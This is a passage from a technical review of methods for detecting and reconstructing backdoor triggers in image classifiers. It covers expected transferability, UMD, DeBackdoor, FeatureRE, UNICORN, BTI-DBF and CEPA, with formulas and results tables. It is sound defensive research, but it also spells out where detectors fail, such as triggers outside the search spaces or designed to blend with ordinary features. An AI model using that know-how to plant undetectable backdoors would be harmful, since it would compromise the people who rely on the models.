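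This affected how well the reconstruction worked as a filter. Wang and colleagues rejected any image that activated these neurons above a threshold, which they set so that it also rejected 5% of clean images. In the first four models, the filter missed less than 1.63% of the images with the attacker's trigger. In the two Trojan Attack models, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%.

Retraining depends less on how closely the reconstructed trigger matches the attacker's. When Wang and colleagues retrained the six models with the reconstructed trigger, the highest remaining attack success rate was 6.7%, compared with 1.4% when they used the attacker's own trigger.

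### Expected transferability

Tests that look for an unusually small trigger need several clean classes for comparison. A model with two classes, such as one that classifies scans as healthy or diseased, has too few. For such models, Xiang and colleagues developed expected transferability (ET), which measures how often a trigger fitted to one image also works on another. They calculate ET separately for each class.

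Let x be a clean image and let v*(x) be the smallest added pattern, in l2 size, that changes its label. A practical search rarely finds exactly this pattern, so the definition also accepts any pattern that changes the label and is at most ε larger. Another image y from the same class belongs to the transferable set of x, written T(x), if at least one of these patterns also changes the label of y. ET is the probability that this happens for two random images X and Y from the class:

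ET = P(Y ∈ T(X))

This is similar to the attack success rate, on held-out images, of a trigger that the defender fitted to a single image. It is slightly less strict, because y counts if any of the accepted patterns works on it.

For any two images, the transfer can work in both directions, in one direction or in neither. Let P_MT be the probability that it works in both and P_NT the probability that it works in neither. Xiang and colleagues prove that

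ET = 1/2 + 1/2(P_MT − P_NT)

P(Y ∈ T(X)) and P(X ∈ T(Y)) are equal because X and Y are random images from the same class. Their sum is the probability that at least one direction works, 1 − P_NT, plus the probability that both do, P_MT. Dividing this sum by two gives the formula.

For example, five images form ten pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes 20 tests.

| | Both directions | One direction | Neither | ET from the formula | Successful tests |
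|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 8 pairs | 1 pair | 1 pair | 0.5 + 0.5(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.85 | 17 of 20 |
| Clean | 1 pair | 3 pairs | 6 pairs | 0.5 + 0.5(0.1 − 0.6) = 0.25 | 5 of 20 |

### Why the threshold is 1/2

In a clean model, the same kind of change might move every image towards the other class, with some images further from the boundary than others. A pattern just strong enough for one image then also works on every closer image and fails on every further one. For any two images, the transfer therefore works in exactly one direction, so P_MT and P_NT are both zero and ET is 1/2.

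In most clean models, different images also need different kinds of change, so in many pairs neither image's change works on the other, which brings ET below 1/2. Xiang and colleagues prove that ET can't exceed 1/2 for a simplified clean classifier in which the two classes lie in perpendicular subspaces. For real networks, they rely on experiments. For each of six clean models, they took 50 pairs of images and searched for the smallest pattern that worked on both images in a pair. For most pairs, this pattern was larger than the one either image needed separately.

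In a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger works on nearly every source image. If the trigger is among the accepted patterns for both images in a pair, the pattern found for each image also works on the other, so the mutual-transfer probability P_MT is high and the expected transferability ET exceeds 1/2.

This argument requires the search to be slightly inexact. If the search returned only the smallest pattern for each image, two images could transfer to each other only if their smallest patterns were exactly the same size, which almost never happens. P_MT would be zero, and ET couldn't exceed 1/2 even in a backdoored model. At the other extreme, Xiang and colleagues prove that ET is exactly 1 if the attacker's trigger works on every image and is no larger than ε. Real searches probably fall between these extremes, so the theorems don't guarantee that the threshold works for them.

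The same formula applies to patches, because the proof doesn't depend on how the trigger changes an image. The defender only has to use the patch with the smallest mask instead of the smallest added pattern. Both kinds of trigger therefore have the same threshold, whereas a size cutoff would have to be different for each.

The theory is weaker for patches, however. Xiang and colleagues argue that two clean images almost never need masks of the same size, which would be true if mask sizes varied continuously. But their masks cover each pixel fully or not at all, so two images could easily need the same number of pixels covered. The evidence for using 1/2 with patches therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

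### How well did the threshold work?

To estimate ET, Xiang and colleagues search for a trigger on one image from a random starting point and apply it to all the others. They repeat this from new starting points until four searches in a row move no additional images. The first image's score is the share of the other images moved by at least one of its triggers, and the estimate of ET is the average score over all the images.

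The tests used two-class models made from six datasets, with 20 clean images per class. Some models had a backdoor for one class and some for both, and a detection counted only if the method identified every target class.

| Dataset | Perturbation triggers detected | Patch triggers detected | False alarms, perturbation search | False alarms, patch search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 6 of 45 |
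| CIFAR-100 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| TinyImageNet | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Clothing pictures | 20 of 20 | not tested | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| MNIST digits | 20 of 20 | not tested | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Total | 136 of 145 | 103 of 105 | 0 of 145 | 14 of 145 |

Xiang and colleagues ran the perturbation search on models attacked with added patterns and the patch search on models attacked with patches. A defender wouldn't know which search to use, so the researchers suggest running both. That would have flagged at least as many of the attacked models, but also 14 of the 145 clean ones (9.7%).

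They attribute the missed backdoors mainly to poor reconstructions. In one missed CIFAR-100 model, the reconstructed pattern looked nothing like the attacker's. On STL-10, the method missed four of the 20 models even though the attackers' added patterns worked on 98.8% of images on average, so weak attacks don't seem to explain those misses.

They suggest that the false alarms occur because some clean classes have a distinctive feature that fits into a small patch. If the search finds this feature for one image, it will probably work on others, which would make it a natural trigger. ET can therefore distinguish a backdoor from changes that work on only one image, but it can't distinguish a planted trigger from a natural one that works on most images.

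The main advantage of ET was that the same threshold worked across datasets. The best cutoff on trigger size varied from one dataset to another, and a defender without clean models for comparison would have had no way to choose it.

ET also needs few images. With five per class, detection was still fairly good on the CIFAR-10 models with added patterns. With two per class, the method detected about 80% of the attacked models and flagged fewer than 10% of the clean ones. The estimate from two images can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and Xiang and colleagues counted an estimate of 1/2 as an error for both clean and attacked models.

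### More than two classes

For a model with more classes, Xiang and colleagues treat all classes except the suspected target as one large source class. They compared this approach with the 2019 size test for added patterns on models with five CIFAR-10 classes. They also tried the 2019 search with a MAD test instead of its original statistics.

| Method | One backdoor detected | Two backdoors detected | Clean models passed |
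|---|---|---|---|
| ET | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 2019 size test | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2019 search with MAD | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The 2019 size test allows for only one target class, so a second one distorts its estimate of the normal size. With MAD, two target classes out of five have a large effect on the median. ET avoids this problem because it doesn't compare classes with each other.

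In these experiments, every class except the target was a source. Pooling the classes could hide a backdoor with only one source class. In a ten-class model, only about 1 in 81 random pairs of images from the nine pooled classes would have both images from the source class. Unless the trigger also worked on many images from other classes, ET would stay close to its value for a clean model.

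## What can a defender do without knowing which kind of trigger was used?

A defender who receives a model can't tell in advance whether an attacker added a pattern or stamped a patch. The simplest solution is to search for each kind of trigger separately and raise an alarm if either search finds a backdoor, as Xiang and colleagues suggested in 2022 for models with two classes.

A defender who searches for only one kind of trigger can miss the other. *BaDExpert* (2023) compared defences on twelve attacks. Two of the defences, Neural Cleanse and MOTH, reconstruct triggers. They worked against patches but failed against triggers that change the whole picture, such as SIG, which adds a faint wave pattern.

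### The cost of running both

The first drawback of using both methods is the time they take. Running the 2019 search for added patterns and Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 model would have taken about 27 minutes in total.

Running both tests also raises the false-alarm rate. If each test wrongly flags 5% of clean models and their errors are independent, a clean model passes both with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the combined false-alarm rate is 9.75%. With five such tests, it would be 22.6%.

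The errors may not be independent, because both searches run on the same model. Two classes that the model separates poorly may have both an unusually small pattern and an unusually small patch. The combined false-positive rate would stay at 5% if the two tests always flagged the same clean models, and would rise to 10% if they never flagged the same one.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the combined rate of two tests from exceeding 5%, the defender runs each at 2.5%. This limit holds whether or not the tests' errors are independent.

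The correction makes each test less sensitive. For example, suppose clean models have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and backdoored models have the same spread around a mean of 3. Lowering a test's false positive rate from 5% to 2.5% raises the threshold for flagging a model from 1.64 to 1.96, which cuts the share of backdoored models detected from 91% to 85%.

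A defender can divide a false-alarm rate between tests only if the rate is known. Fixed cutoffs, such as 1/2 for expected transferability, don't come with a known rate, so the defender would have to measure it on a collection of clean models, which most defenders don't have.

### UMD: does a trigger for one class pair work on another?

UMD, the detector that Xiang and colleagues published in 2023, searches for both perturbation and patch triggers and flags a model if either search leads to a detection. It also handles backdoors with several target classes, where a test for one unusually small trigger tends to fail.

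Suppose one trigger makes a model classify cats as ships and dogs as aeroplanes. The defender uses cat pictures to reconstruct a trigger that makes the model predict "ship". If the reconstructed trigger resembles the attacker's, applying it to dog pictures should make the model predict "aeroplane". If the model is clean, there is no particular reason to expect a change that makes it classify cats as ships to also make it classify dogs as aeroplanes.

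UMD reconstructs a trigger for every class pair. It then applies each trigger to the source images of every other pair and measures the share that the model assigns to that other pair's target class. This share is the transferability from the first pair to the second. Expected transferability is a different measure, which compares images within one class. Ten classes have 90 class pairs, which gives 90 × 89 = 8,010 transferabilities.

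Xiang and colleagues prove that a backdoor pair's trigger transfers at least as well to another backdoor pair as to a clean pair. The proof assumes a perfectly successful attack and a perfect reconstruction, so for real models it only explains why the method might work.

The next step is to find a group of class pairs that seem to share a trigger. UMD gives each possible group this score:

score = (lowest average transferability between a member and the other members, in both directions) − (highest average transferability from the group to a pair outside it)

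For example, suppose that an attack uses three class pairs. Transferability is 0.9 between any two of them and 0.1 everywhere else.

| Group | Weakest member | Strongest outsider | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the backdoor pairs | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| All three backdoor pairs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| All three and a clean pair | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Without the second term, the first two groups would tie, and in practice UMD would tend to pick just the two pairs that transfer best to each other.

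There are far too many groups to try them all. UMD starts with two pairs that transfer well, keeps adding whichever pair gives the highest score, and then picks the best group it has seen. It does this five times from different starting points. Each source class can appear only once in a group, because one trigger can't make the model classify cats as both ships and frogs.

### Testing the size of a whole group

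UMD finds a best group even in a clean model, so it still has to test whether the group's triggers are unusually small. As in the 2019 size test, it uses the reciprocal of each size:

r = (median of 1/size in the group − median of 1/size outside it) / (1.4826 × MAD outside it)

Calculating the MAD only from pairs outside the group keeps the backdoor's own triggers from distorting it. Using the group's median prevents a single natural trigger in the group from causing a false alarm.

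The threshold for r rises with N, the number of pairs outside the group:

threshold = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N))

Φ⁻¹ gives the value below which a given share of a normal distribution lies. For ten classes and a group of five pairs, N is 85 and the threshold is about 3.24. For 43 classes and a group of 30, N is 1,776 and the threshold is about 4.02. Neural Cleanse uses a threshold of 2 in both cases.

A Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold only slightly here. Replacing 0.95 with 0.975 in the first example raises it from 3.24 to 3.43.

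### How well did UMD work?

Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on 280 backdoored models. The models classified CIFAR-10 pictures, German traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB), or photographs from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes (Imagenette). The perturbation trigger was an X made by brightening both diagonals of the picture by 5/255 on CIFAR-10 and 15/255 on the other two datasets. The patch trigger was a square with random colours at a random position, two, three or eight pixels wide depending on the dataset.

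Each dataset had five kinds of attack, ranging from a single target class for all source classes to a different target for each source class. Xiang and colleagues excluded two groups of patch attacks on Imagenette because most attacks in those groups had failed.

They compared UMD with five other detectors: Neural Cleanse, K-Arm, their own 2019 search for added patterns, ABS and MNTD. ABS looks for neurons that strongly raise the score of one class and reconstructs triggers that activate them. MNTD trains a separate classifier on many clean and backdoored models to tell the two apart. The table shows the average share of backdoored models that each method detected.

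| Detector | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | Clean models passed, out of ten each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMD | 91% | 91% | 85% | 9, 9, 8 |
| K-Arm | 74% | 87% | 77% | set in advance |
| ABS | 37% | 20% | 72% | set in advance |
| MNTD | 35% | 14% | 45% | set in advance |
| 2019 search | 41% | 51% | 27% | 7, 2, 8 |
| Neural Cleanse | 31% | 42% | 30% | 6, 9, 9 |

Xiang and colleagues gave K-Arm, ABS and MNTD an advantage by choosing the thresholds that detected the most attacks at an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. A defender with a single model couldn't choose thresholds this way.

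UMD's lead comes from the attacks with several target classes, so the comparison doesn't show how much UMD gained from running two searches. Neural Cleanse and the 2019 search each look for one kind of trigger, but they also assume a single target class, and most of these attacks had several. When all sources shared one target, K-Arm detected 100%, 100% and 90% of the models on the three datasets, slightly more than UMD's 90%, 95% and 90%.

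Checking transferability greatly reduced false alarms. When Xiang and colleagues tested the trigger sizes for all class pairs without grouping them, they flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 models, even at a confidence level of 99.9%, evidently because some class pairs in every model had small natural triggers. A simpler transferability check reduced the false alarms to six, and the full method reduced them to one.

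UMD still flagged four of the 30 clean models across the three datasets. Running two independent tests on each model, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would flag four or more about a third of the time, so chance alone could explain this count. But all four were still flagged when the confidence level was raised from 95% to 99%, where chance would produce four or more false alarms only about 0.3% of the time. Their scores were well above the threshold, probably because of natural triggers, so a Bonferroni correction would not have helped. Raising the level to 99.9% removed two of the false alarms, but detection on Imagenette fell to between 60% and 90%, depending on the attack.

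UMD identified class pairs in the CIFAR-10 models. Retraining the models with the triggers reconstructed for those pairs reduced the average attack success rate to 11.2% or less for each of the four kinds of attack tested.

Checking one model took about 0.3 hours for CIFAR-10, 2.5 hours for GTSRB and 4.3 hours for Imagenette. Most of that time was spent reconstructing a trigger for every class pair.

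### Why a stricter search can give a worse trigger

Requiring a reconstructed trigger to work on every clean image could rule out even the attacker's own trigger. In the attacks that gave each source class a different target, the added X worked on 87% of CIFAR-10 images on average and 82% of Imagenette images. The network has to recognise a cat before it can assign it the target class for cats, so the attack success rate is unlikely to exceed the model's ordinary accuracy.

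A trigger that works on 87% of images has about a 25% chance of working on all ten images in a random sample. If the defender requires success on all ten, the search has to keep changing the trigger until the last images switch class, and the result may look less like the attacker's trigger and transfer less well. Xiang and colleagues recommend a target success rate that is high but not clearly above the model's accuracy, and they use 90%. UMD worked about equally well with the lower rates they tried.

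Using more images can also make the reconstruction worse. A change that turns many different cats into ships may have to contain something that looks like a ship. It will then turn dogs into ships too, so clean class pairs with the same target will seem to share a backdoor. With only a few images, the search can find a change that exploits peculiarities of those images and is less likely to work on other classes, while a real backdoor trigger transfers however many images are used.

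UMD therefore uses 10 images per class for the perturbation search and 20 for the patch search. For a new model, Xiang and colleagues suggest starting with 15 or more images per class and counting the high transferability values. A backdoor in a ten-class model can link at most ten class pairs, which produces 90 high values. If the count is more than twice that number, the defender halves the number of images and tries again.

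### DeBackdoor: a search space for every type

UMD's searches need the model's weights, whereas DeBackdoor, the 2025 method by Popovic and colleagues, needs only the probabilities that the model returns. It has a separate search space for each type of trigger:

| Type | What the search can change |
|---|---|
| Patch | position, size, shape and colours |
| Blended | the pattern and its opacity at each pixel |
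| Warp | the grid of shifts |
| LIRA (learned noise that differs for each picture) | one faint noise pattern for all pictures |

The list has no separate entry for a perturbation trigger. The noise pattern used against LIRA comes closest, because it is faint and fixed and covers the whole picture.

Because the attack success rate moves in jumps, Popovic and colleagues smooth it to guide the search. For each picture, they calculate the margin d, which is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class. They then average this value over the pictures:

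1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

The larger λ is, the closer the average comes to the ordinary success rate. With λ = 10, raising the margin from −0.3 to −0.1 raises a picture's value from 0.05 to 0.27, although the model's prediction hasn't changed. (Popovic and colleagues recommend λ = 0.6. Since d lies between −1 and 1, the formula would then give only values from 35% to 65%, so their reported scores of nearly 100% must use a different scale.)

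The simulated annealing for each target class has five steps:

1. Choose a random trigger of the given type.
2. Make a small random change, such as moving a patch or recolouring one of its pixels.
3. Calculate the smoothed success rate of the new trigger on 32 clean pictures.
4. Keep the new trigger if it scores higher. If it doesn't, keep it anyway with a probability that starts near 1 and falls to 0 during the search.
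5. Repeat from step 2, usually 10,000 times.

After the last step, the defender flags the model if the best trigger for any class scores above 95%. The defender judges each class separately, so several target classes don't cause the problem they cause for outlier tests.

### Results by type, and the cost

Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on models with patch and blended triggers from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition. It separated all the models with blended triggers from the clean ones. It did the same for patches on three of the four datasets, but on MNIST digits its AUROC fell to 0.9. Some of the MNIST patches were as large as 10 by 10 pixels on 28-by-28 images, and a patch that large can redraw the digit. Every wrong target class DeBackdoor identified was the digit 8, which is easy to make from other digits.

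They also trained models with patches, blends and photo filters on four datasets. This table gives the range of detection rates across the datasets, with false-alarm rates of at most 4%:

| Trigger | All classes are sources | One source class |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 88–100% |
| Blend | 90–100% | 76–100% |
| Filter | 96–100% | 74–100% |

Neural Cleanse detected 75% to 100% of the patches when all classes were sources, but at most 23% when only one class was. However, Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for other detectors from an earlier paper.

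These results are for attacks that the listed search spaces largely cover. Popovic and colleagues don't report how often at least one of the searches flags a clean model. If three searches each had a false-alarm rate of 4% and their errors were independent, at least one would flag 11.5% of clean models.

For a CIFAR-10 model, the searches took about 66 seconds per class for patches, 53 for blends, 18 for warps and 9 for LIRA. Running all four searches on ten classes would take about 24 minutes. For a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, it would take about an hour and a half. But if the backdoor might work on only one source class, the defender may need to search all 1,806 class pairs, which would take about 65 hours on one graphics processor.

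The number of queries is also a problem for a defender who can only query the model over the internet. Testing 10,000 triggers on 32 pictures takes 320,000 queries for each class and trigger type.

### Triggers outside every listed form

Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software because it scans for known kinds of attack and may miss a new kind until someone adds a search space for it. *MM-BD* (2022) criticizes other detectors that try several trigger types for the same weakness. A detector can also miss a trigger of a known type if the trigger falls outside the limits of the search. *Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe* (2022) points out that triggers vary in size, position and transparency, and that detectors can fail on combinations they weren't built for.

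Searching for more trigger types takes more time and gives clean models more chances to be wrongly flagged. Some backdoors may escape any search of this kind. According to Reese and colleagues, reconstruction can be difficult when the attacker designs a trigger to be indistinguishable from ordinary patterns in the data.

An unlisted trigger can still sometimes be detected, because a backdoored model often responds to changes that the attacker didn't choose. In one test, the trigger was a green meadow, and the models misclassified any ram standing in one. DeBackdoor detected all of these models without a false alarm, while the next best method detected 62%. UMD detected all ten models with a trigger that was different for each picture. It also detected 36 of 40 models with blended triggers, by searching the network's features instead of the pixels.

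A substitute trigger may work less well than the real one, however. LIRA's noise is different for each picture, so DeBackdoor can only approximate it with a fixed pattern. These are the average scores of the best triggers it found:

| Models | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.8% | 10.2% | 16.0% |
| LIRA, one target class | 75.0% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| LIRA, a different target for each source | 67.8% | 59.3% | 97.5% |

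The AUROC was 1.00 in all six cases, but in four of them the average backdoored model scored below the 95% threshold, so a defender using that threshold would have missed many backdoored models. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when the search only approximates the attack, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger type can't tell when it does. A threshold of 50% for every search would leave almost no margin in the search for warps, where clean MNIST models scored 48.1% on average. Each search would need its own threshold, and choosing one requires clean models for comparison.

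## Can one reconstruction method recover both kinds?

Several methods published since 2022 constrain what a trigger does inside the network and put few limits on how it changes the pixels, so that they don't depend on a list of trigger types.

A classifier computes features from the pixels, layer by layer, and its last layers turn these features into a label. If a backdoor makes the network predict one class for every triggered picture, the network must compute similar features for those pictures at some layer, whether the trigger is a patch or an added pattern. The defender can search for any small change to the pictures that produces this similarity.

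In 2019, Xiang and colleagues had already searched the features for a fixed change, but such a change need not match any real image. The four methods below change the pixels and then examine the features, so the defender can also look at the altered images.

### FeatureRE: the trigger fixes a few feature values

Wang, Mei and colleagues introduced FeatureRE, the oldest of the four, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022). They trained CIFAR-10 networks with six kinds of backdoor, including a patch and SIG, the faint wave added to the whole picture. They picked out the 3% of neurons in the last convolutional layer that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered pictures activated these neurons about equally strongly, regardless of what else they showed, but clean pictures did not.

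Suppose that a network has only three features and the trigger always sets the third one to 8. Three triggered pictures might then have the features (2, 5, 8), (7, 1, 8) and (4, 4, 8). These points all lie on one flat plane, although they can be anywhere on it. In a space with more dimensions, such a flat surface is a hyperplane. (If the trigger fixes several features, the points lie where several hyperplanes meet.)

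FeatureRE searches for this surface by applying the patch formula to features instead of pixels. It minimises this loss for a suspected target class t:

loss = −log p(t | (1 − m)a + mu)

Here a is the features of a clean picture, m is a mask over the features, and u is the average of the features that triggered pictures produce. The triggered pictures come from a U-Net, a network that turns one picture into another of the same size, and it can learn to stamp a patch, add a pattern or change the picture in some other way.

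The search has four steps for each class pair:

1. Run clean source images through the U-Net to get triggered pictures, and average their features to get u.
2. Adjust the U-Net to lower the loss, with a penalty if the pictures change too much or their masked features differ too much from one another.
3. Adjust the mask to lower the loss, with a penalty if it covers more than 5% of the features.
4. Repeat these steps, then put the masked values of u into the features of clean images and count how many the network assigns to the target class.

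The defender flags the model if this share exceeds 80% for any pair. The share measures the effect of altered features, so the U-Net's images could have a lower success rate.

With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE detected all 20 CIFAR-10 models with a patch trigger and all ten with SIG. It also detected 18 of 20 models with a filter trigger, 18 of 20 with a warp and 19 of 20 with a trigger that differed for each image. It flagged one clean model in each of these tests. K-Arm, the patch search that chooses which classes to examine, detected every model with a patch trigger without a false alarm, but none with a filter trigger.

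Wang, Mei and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93% across six tests, one with patches and five with warps, filters or triggers that differ for each picture. The average doesn't include SIG, so it mostly measures how well the method handles triggers that neither formula describes. The method relies on the backdoor's features being separate from the ordinary ones, and its accuracy fell to 65% against an attack designed to mix them.

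### UNICORN: a patch in a transformed space

*UNICORN*, from largely the same researchers, keeps the mask and the pattern but lets the search choose the space in which to apply them:

x' = φ⁻¹((1 − m)φ(x) + mu)

The function φ converts a picture into another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the picture unchanged, the formula reduces to the ordinary one for patches and blends.

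*UNICORN* also treats SIG as a trigger that needs no conversion. Without conversion, the patch formula can only approximate an added pattern, but a suitable φ makes the match exact. For example, φ(x) = e⁻ˣ, u = 0 and a mask of 1 − e⁻⁰·², or about 0.18, add 0.2 to a pixel. A pixel at 0.1 becomes 0.905 in the new space. Reducing that by 18% gives 0.741, which converts back to 0.3. A pixel at 0.9 becomes 0.407, then 0.333, then 1.1, which is clipped to 1. Adding 0.2 directly gives the same results. For a pixel that the trigger darkens, φ(x) = eˣ works in the same way.

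This freedom weakens the usual limit on mask size. With φ(x) = e^(−x/10), the same perturbation needs a mask value of only 0.02, although the image changes just as much. The search must therefore also limit the visible change.

Two U-Nets, P and Q, stand in for φ and φ⁻¹. The search adjusts them together with the mask and the pattern to minimise this loss:

loss = −log p(t | x') + w₁‖Q(P(x)) − x‖ + w₂‖m‖ − w₃SSIM(x', x) + w₄D

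The w₁ term makes Q undo what P does. The w₂ term limits the mask to 10% of the transformed space. SSIM measures how similar two pictures look and equals 1 when they are identical. The target for the search is at least 0.85. By default, each weight is zero while its limit is satisfied and rises when it isn't.

The last term, D, tests whether a small share of the features is enough to produce the trigger's effect. The search takes up to a tenth of the features from a triggered picture and the rest from a different, clean picture. If the network still predicts the target class, D is small. In an experiment with a patch backdoor, replacing the other features with those of 100 random clean pictures left the attack success rate at 95.3%.

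This table shows how often reconstructed triggers worked on new pictures, using one network design on CIFAR-10:

| Attacker's trigger | UNICORN | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.6% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Blend | 99.7% | 90.8% | 88.2% |
| Added wave (SIG) | 99.2% | 89.7% | 91.3% |
| Photo filter ("1977") | 96.5% | 63.6% | 65.3% |
| Warp | 99.95% | 61.9% | 62.5% |

The older searches already did fairly well on the first three triggers, and UNICORN's main gain is on the other two. Its success rates for the added wave stayed between 85.5% and 99.6% across 11 combinations of network and dataset. For one patch, the reconstruction was also the right colour and in the right corner.

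For detection, the defender flags a model if the reconstructed trigger for any class works on more than 90% of images. With this rule, UNICORN caught 19 of 20 patch models and flagged one of 20 clean ones, the same as Neural Cleanse. UNICORN also caught all 20 filter models and 18 of 20 warped ones, while Neural Cleanse caught two filter models and eight warped ones. UNICORN took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

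### BTI-DBF: starting with what clean images need

The first two methods have to guess a target class and then look for features that lead to it. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) introduce BTI-DBF in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*. This method starts from the features that the network needs for clean pictures, since the defender has clean pictures but no triggered ones.

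In the first step, they look for a mask c over the features that keeps what the network needs for the correct class y:

loss₁ = −log p(y | cA(x)) + log p(y | (1 − c)A(x))

A(x) stands for the features of a clean picture x. The loss is low when the network classifies the picture correctly from the features inside the mask and wrongly from the rest.

In the second step, they train a U-Net, G, to change each picture so that the features outside the mask move as much as possible and those inside it as little as possible:

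loss₂ = ‖c(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖ − ‖(1 − c)(A(x) − A(G(x)))‖

The changed picture must stay within a set distance of the original. Neither loss uses a target class, so the defender runs one search for the whole model, then applies G to clean pictures and takes the most frequent prediction as the suspected target. The search took about a minute on CIFAR-10, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

The next table shows how often each method identified the correct target class in 50 runs, five on each of ten backdoored models. A random guess would be right 10% of the time.

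| Attacker's trigger | BTI-DBF | UNICORN | FeatureRE | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Blend | 100% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Warp | 100% | 86% | 18% | 16% |
| Different for each picture | 100% | 18% | 22% | 18% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 98% | 34% | 16% | 16% |

All the models in this comparison had backdoors, so it can't show how often a method wrongly flags a clean model. It also includes no attack that adds a fixed pattern to every picture, so perturbation triggers remain untested. BTI-DBF used 2,500 pictures, or 5% of the CIFAR-10 training set, while the FeatureRE and UNICORN papers used ten per class.

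### Does BTI-DBF work on simple triggers?

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) got very different results with the same method, BTI-DBF. They ran it on 20 CIFAR-10 models for each attack. It detected only five of the patch models, none of the blend models and seven of the warp models, but 19 or 20 of the models with each of the two more complex triggers.

They traced the failures to the first step. Nothing limits the size of the mask c, so the search can set nearly all of it to 1. The network then has nearly all its features for the first term and almost none for the second, so it classifies correctly in one case and fails in the other, as the loss requires. In one patch model, the mask's l1 size reached 8,054 out of a possible 8,192. The leftover features gave a loss of 2.17, close to the 2.30 of a network that gives ten classes equal probability. The mask had not isolated a backdoor,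 and the second step had hardly any features to push apart.

Adding the penalty λ‖c‖ to the first loss largely solved the problem. Neural Cleanse puts the same kind of penalty on its mask. The corrected version detected 18 of the 20 patch models, all 20 blend models and 18 warp models, and flagged none of the 20 clean models.

The two groups trained their own networks and measured success differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Later evidence on blends supports the second group. *REFINE* (2025) ran BTI-DBF on one patch and one blended trigger. The method reconstructed the patch well, but its reconstructed blend looked quite different from the real one, and a filter built from that reconstruction cleaned triggered images poorly. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that BTI-DBF also failed on a dense pattern spread over the whole image, and suggests that such a pattern overlaps too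 much with the image's ordinary content.

The repair results conflict as well. Xu, Huang and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 models on G's pictures with the correct labels and reduced the success rate of the attackers' blend to 7.9%. When Xu, Liu and colleagues repeated the repair on their own blended model, the attackers' trigger still worked 100% of the time. The patch's success rate fell to 1.4% in the first experiment and 13.1% in the second.

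Both papers also tested FeatureRE's repair, and they agree that it is weaker against patches and blends. The repair reverses the sign of the features in FeatureRE's mask. FeatureRE's own paper reports that this reduced the average success rate of filters, warps and triggers that differ for each picture from 96.8% to 0.3%. In both re-tests on CIFAR-10, warps and picture-dependent triggers again succeeded less than 1% of the time after the repair. But patches still succeeded 35% of the time in one re-test and 99.8% in the other, and blends succeeded about 40% of the time in both.

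### CEPA: a separate change for each picture

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced CEPA in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. It uses no extra networks. It searches for a separate change, δₓ, to add to each clean picture x, and requires these changes to have nearly the same effect on the features.

This scheme can represent a patch even though its changes are additive, because stamping a patch on picture x adds m(u − x) to it, and δₓ can equal that. For a perturbation trigger, δₓ can be the same pattern for every picture.

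For a suspected target class t, CEPA minimises this loss, averaged over the pictures:

loss = −log p(t | x + δₓ) + λ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²

Here f gives the features at a chosen layer, and μ is the average shift in those features. The first term moves the pictures to the target class, and the second penalises any picture whose features shift differently from the average. The search has three repeated steps:

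1. Adjust each δₓ to lower the loss, and clip the resulting pictures to the allowed range.
2. Recalculate μ as the average shift.
3. Raise λ by half if more than 90% of pictures have switched for five steps in a row, or divide it by 1.5 if fewer have.

The changes start at zero, and the search ends when their average size stops falling while at least 90% of the pictures still switch.

A backdoored class should have a large shared shift and little disagreement. Suppose that three pictures shift two features by (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −1). The average shift, μ, is (5, 0), with length 5, and the typical distance from it, σ, is 0.82, so the ratio σ/‖μ‖ is 0.16. If the shifts were (5, 0), (−2, 4) and (0, −4), the average would be (1, 0) and the ratio would be 4.4. These changes would be ordinary adversarial examples, each shifting the features in a different direction.

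Li and colleagues compare both measures across classes with the MAD test and its usual threshold of 2. They tested one CIFAR-10 model for each trigger and one clean model, with ten clean images per class. These are the anomaly indices:

| Trigger | Shift size, layer 5 | Ratio, layer 5 | Shift size, layer 13 | Ratio, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 27.47 | 2.54 | 9.13 | 3.58 |
| Blend | 7.25 | 2.25 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
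| Warp | 7.11 | 4.12 | 4.10 | 2.72 |
| Added chessboard | 7.48 | 5.72 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 2.02 |

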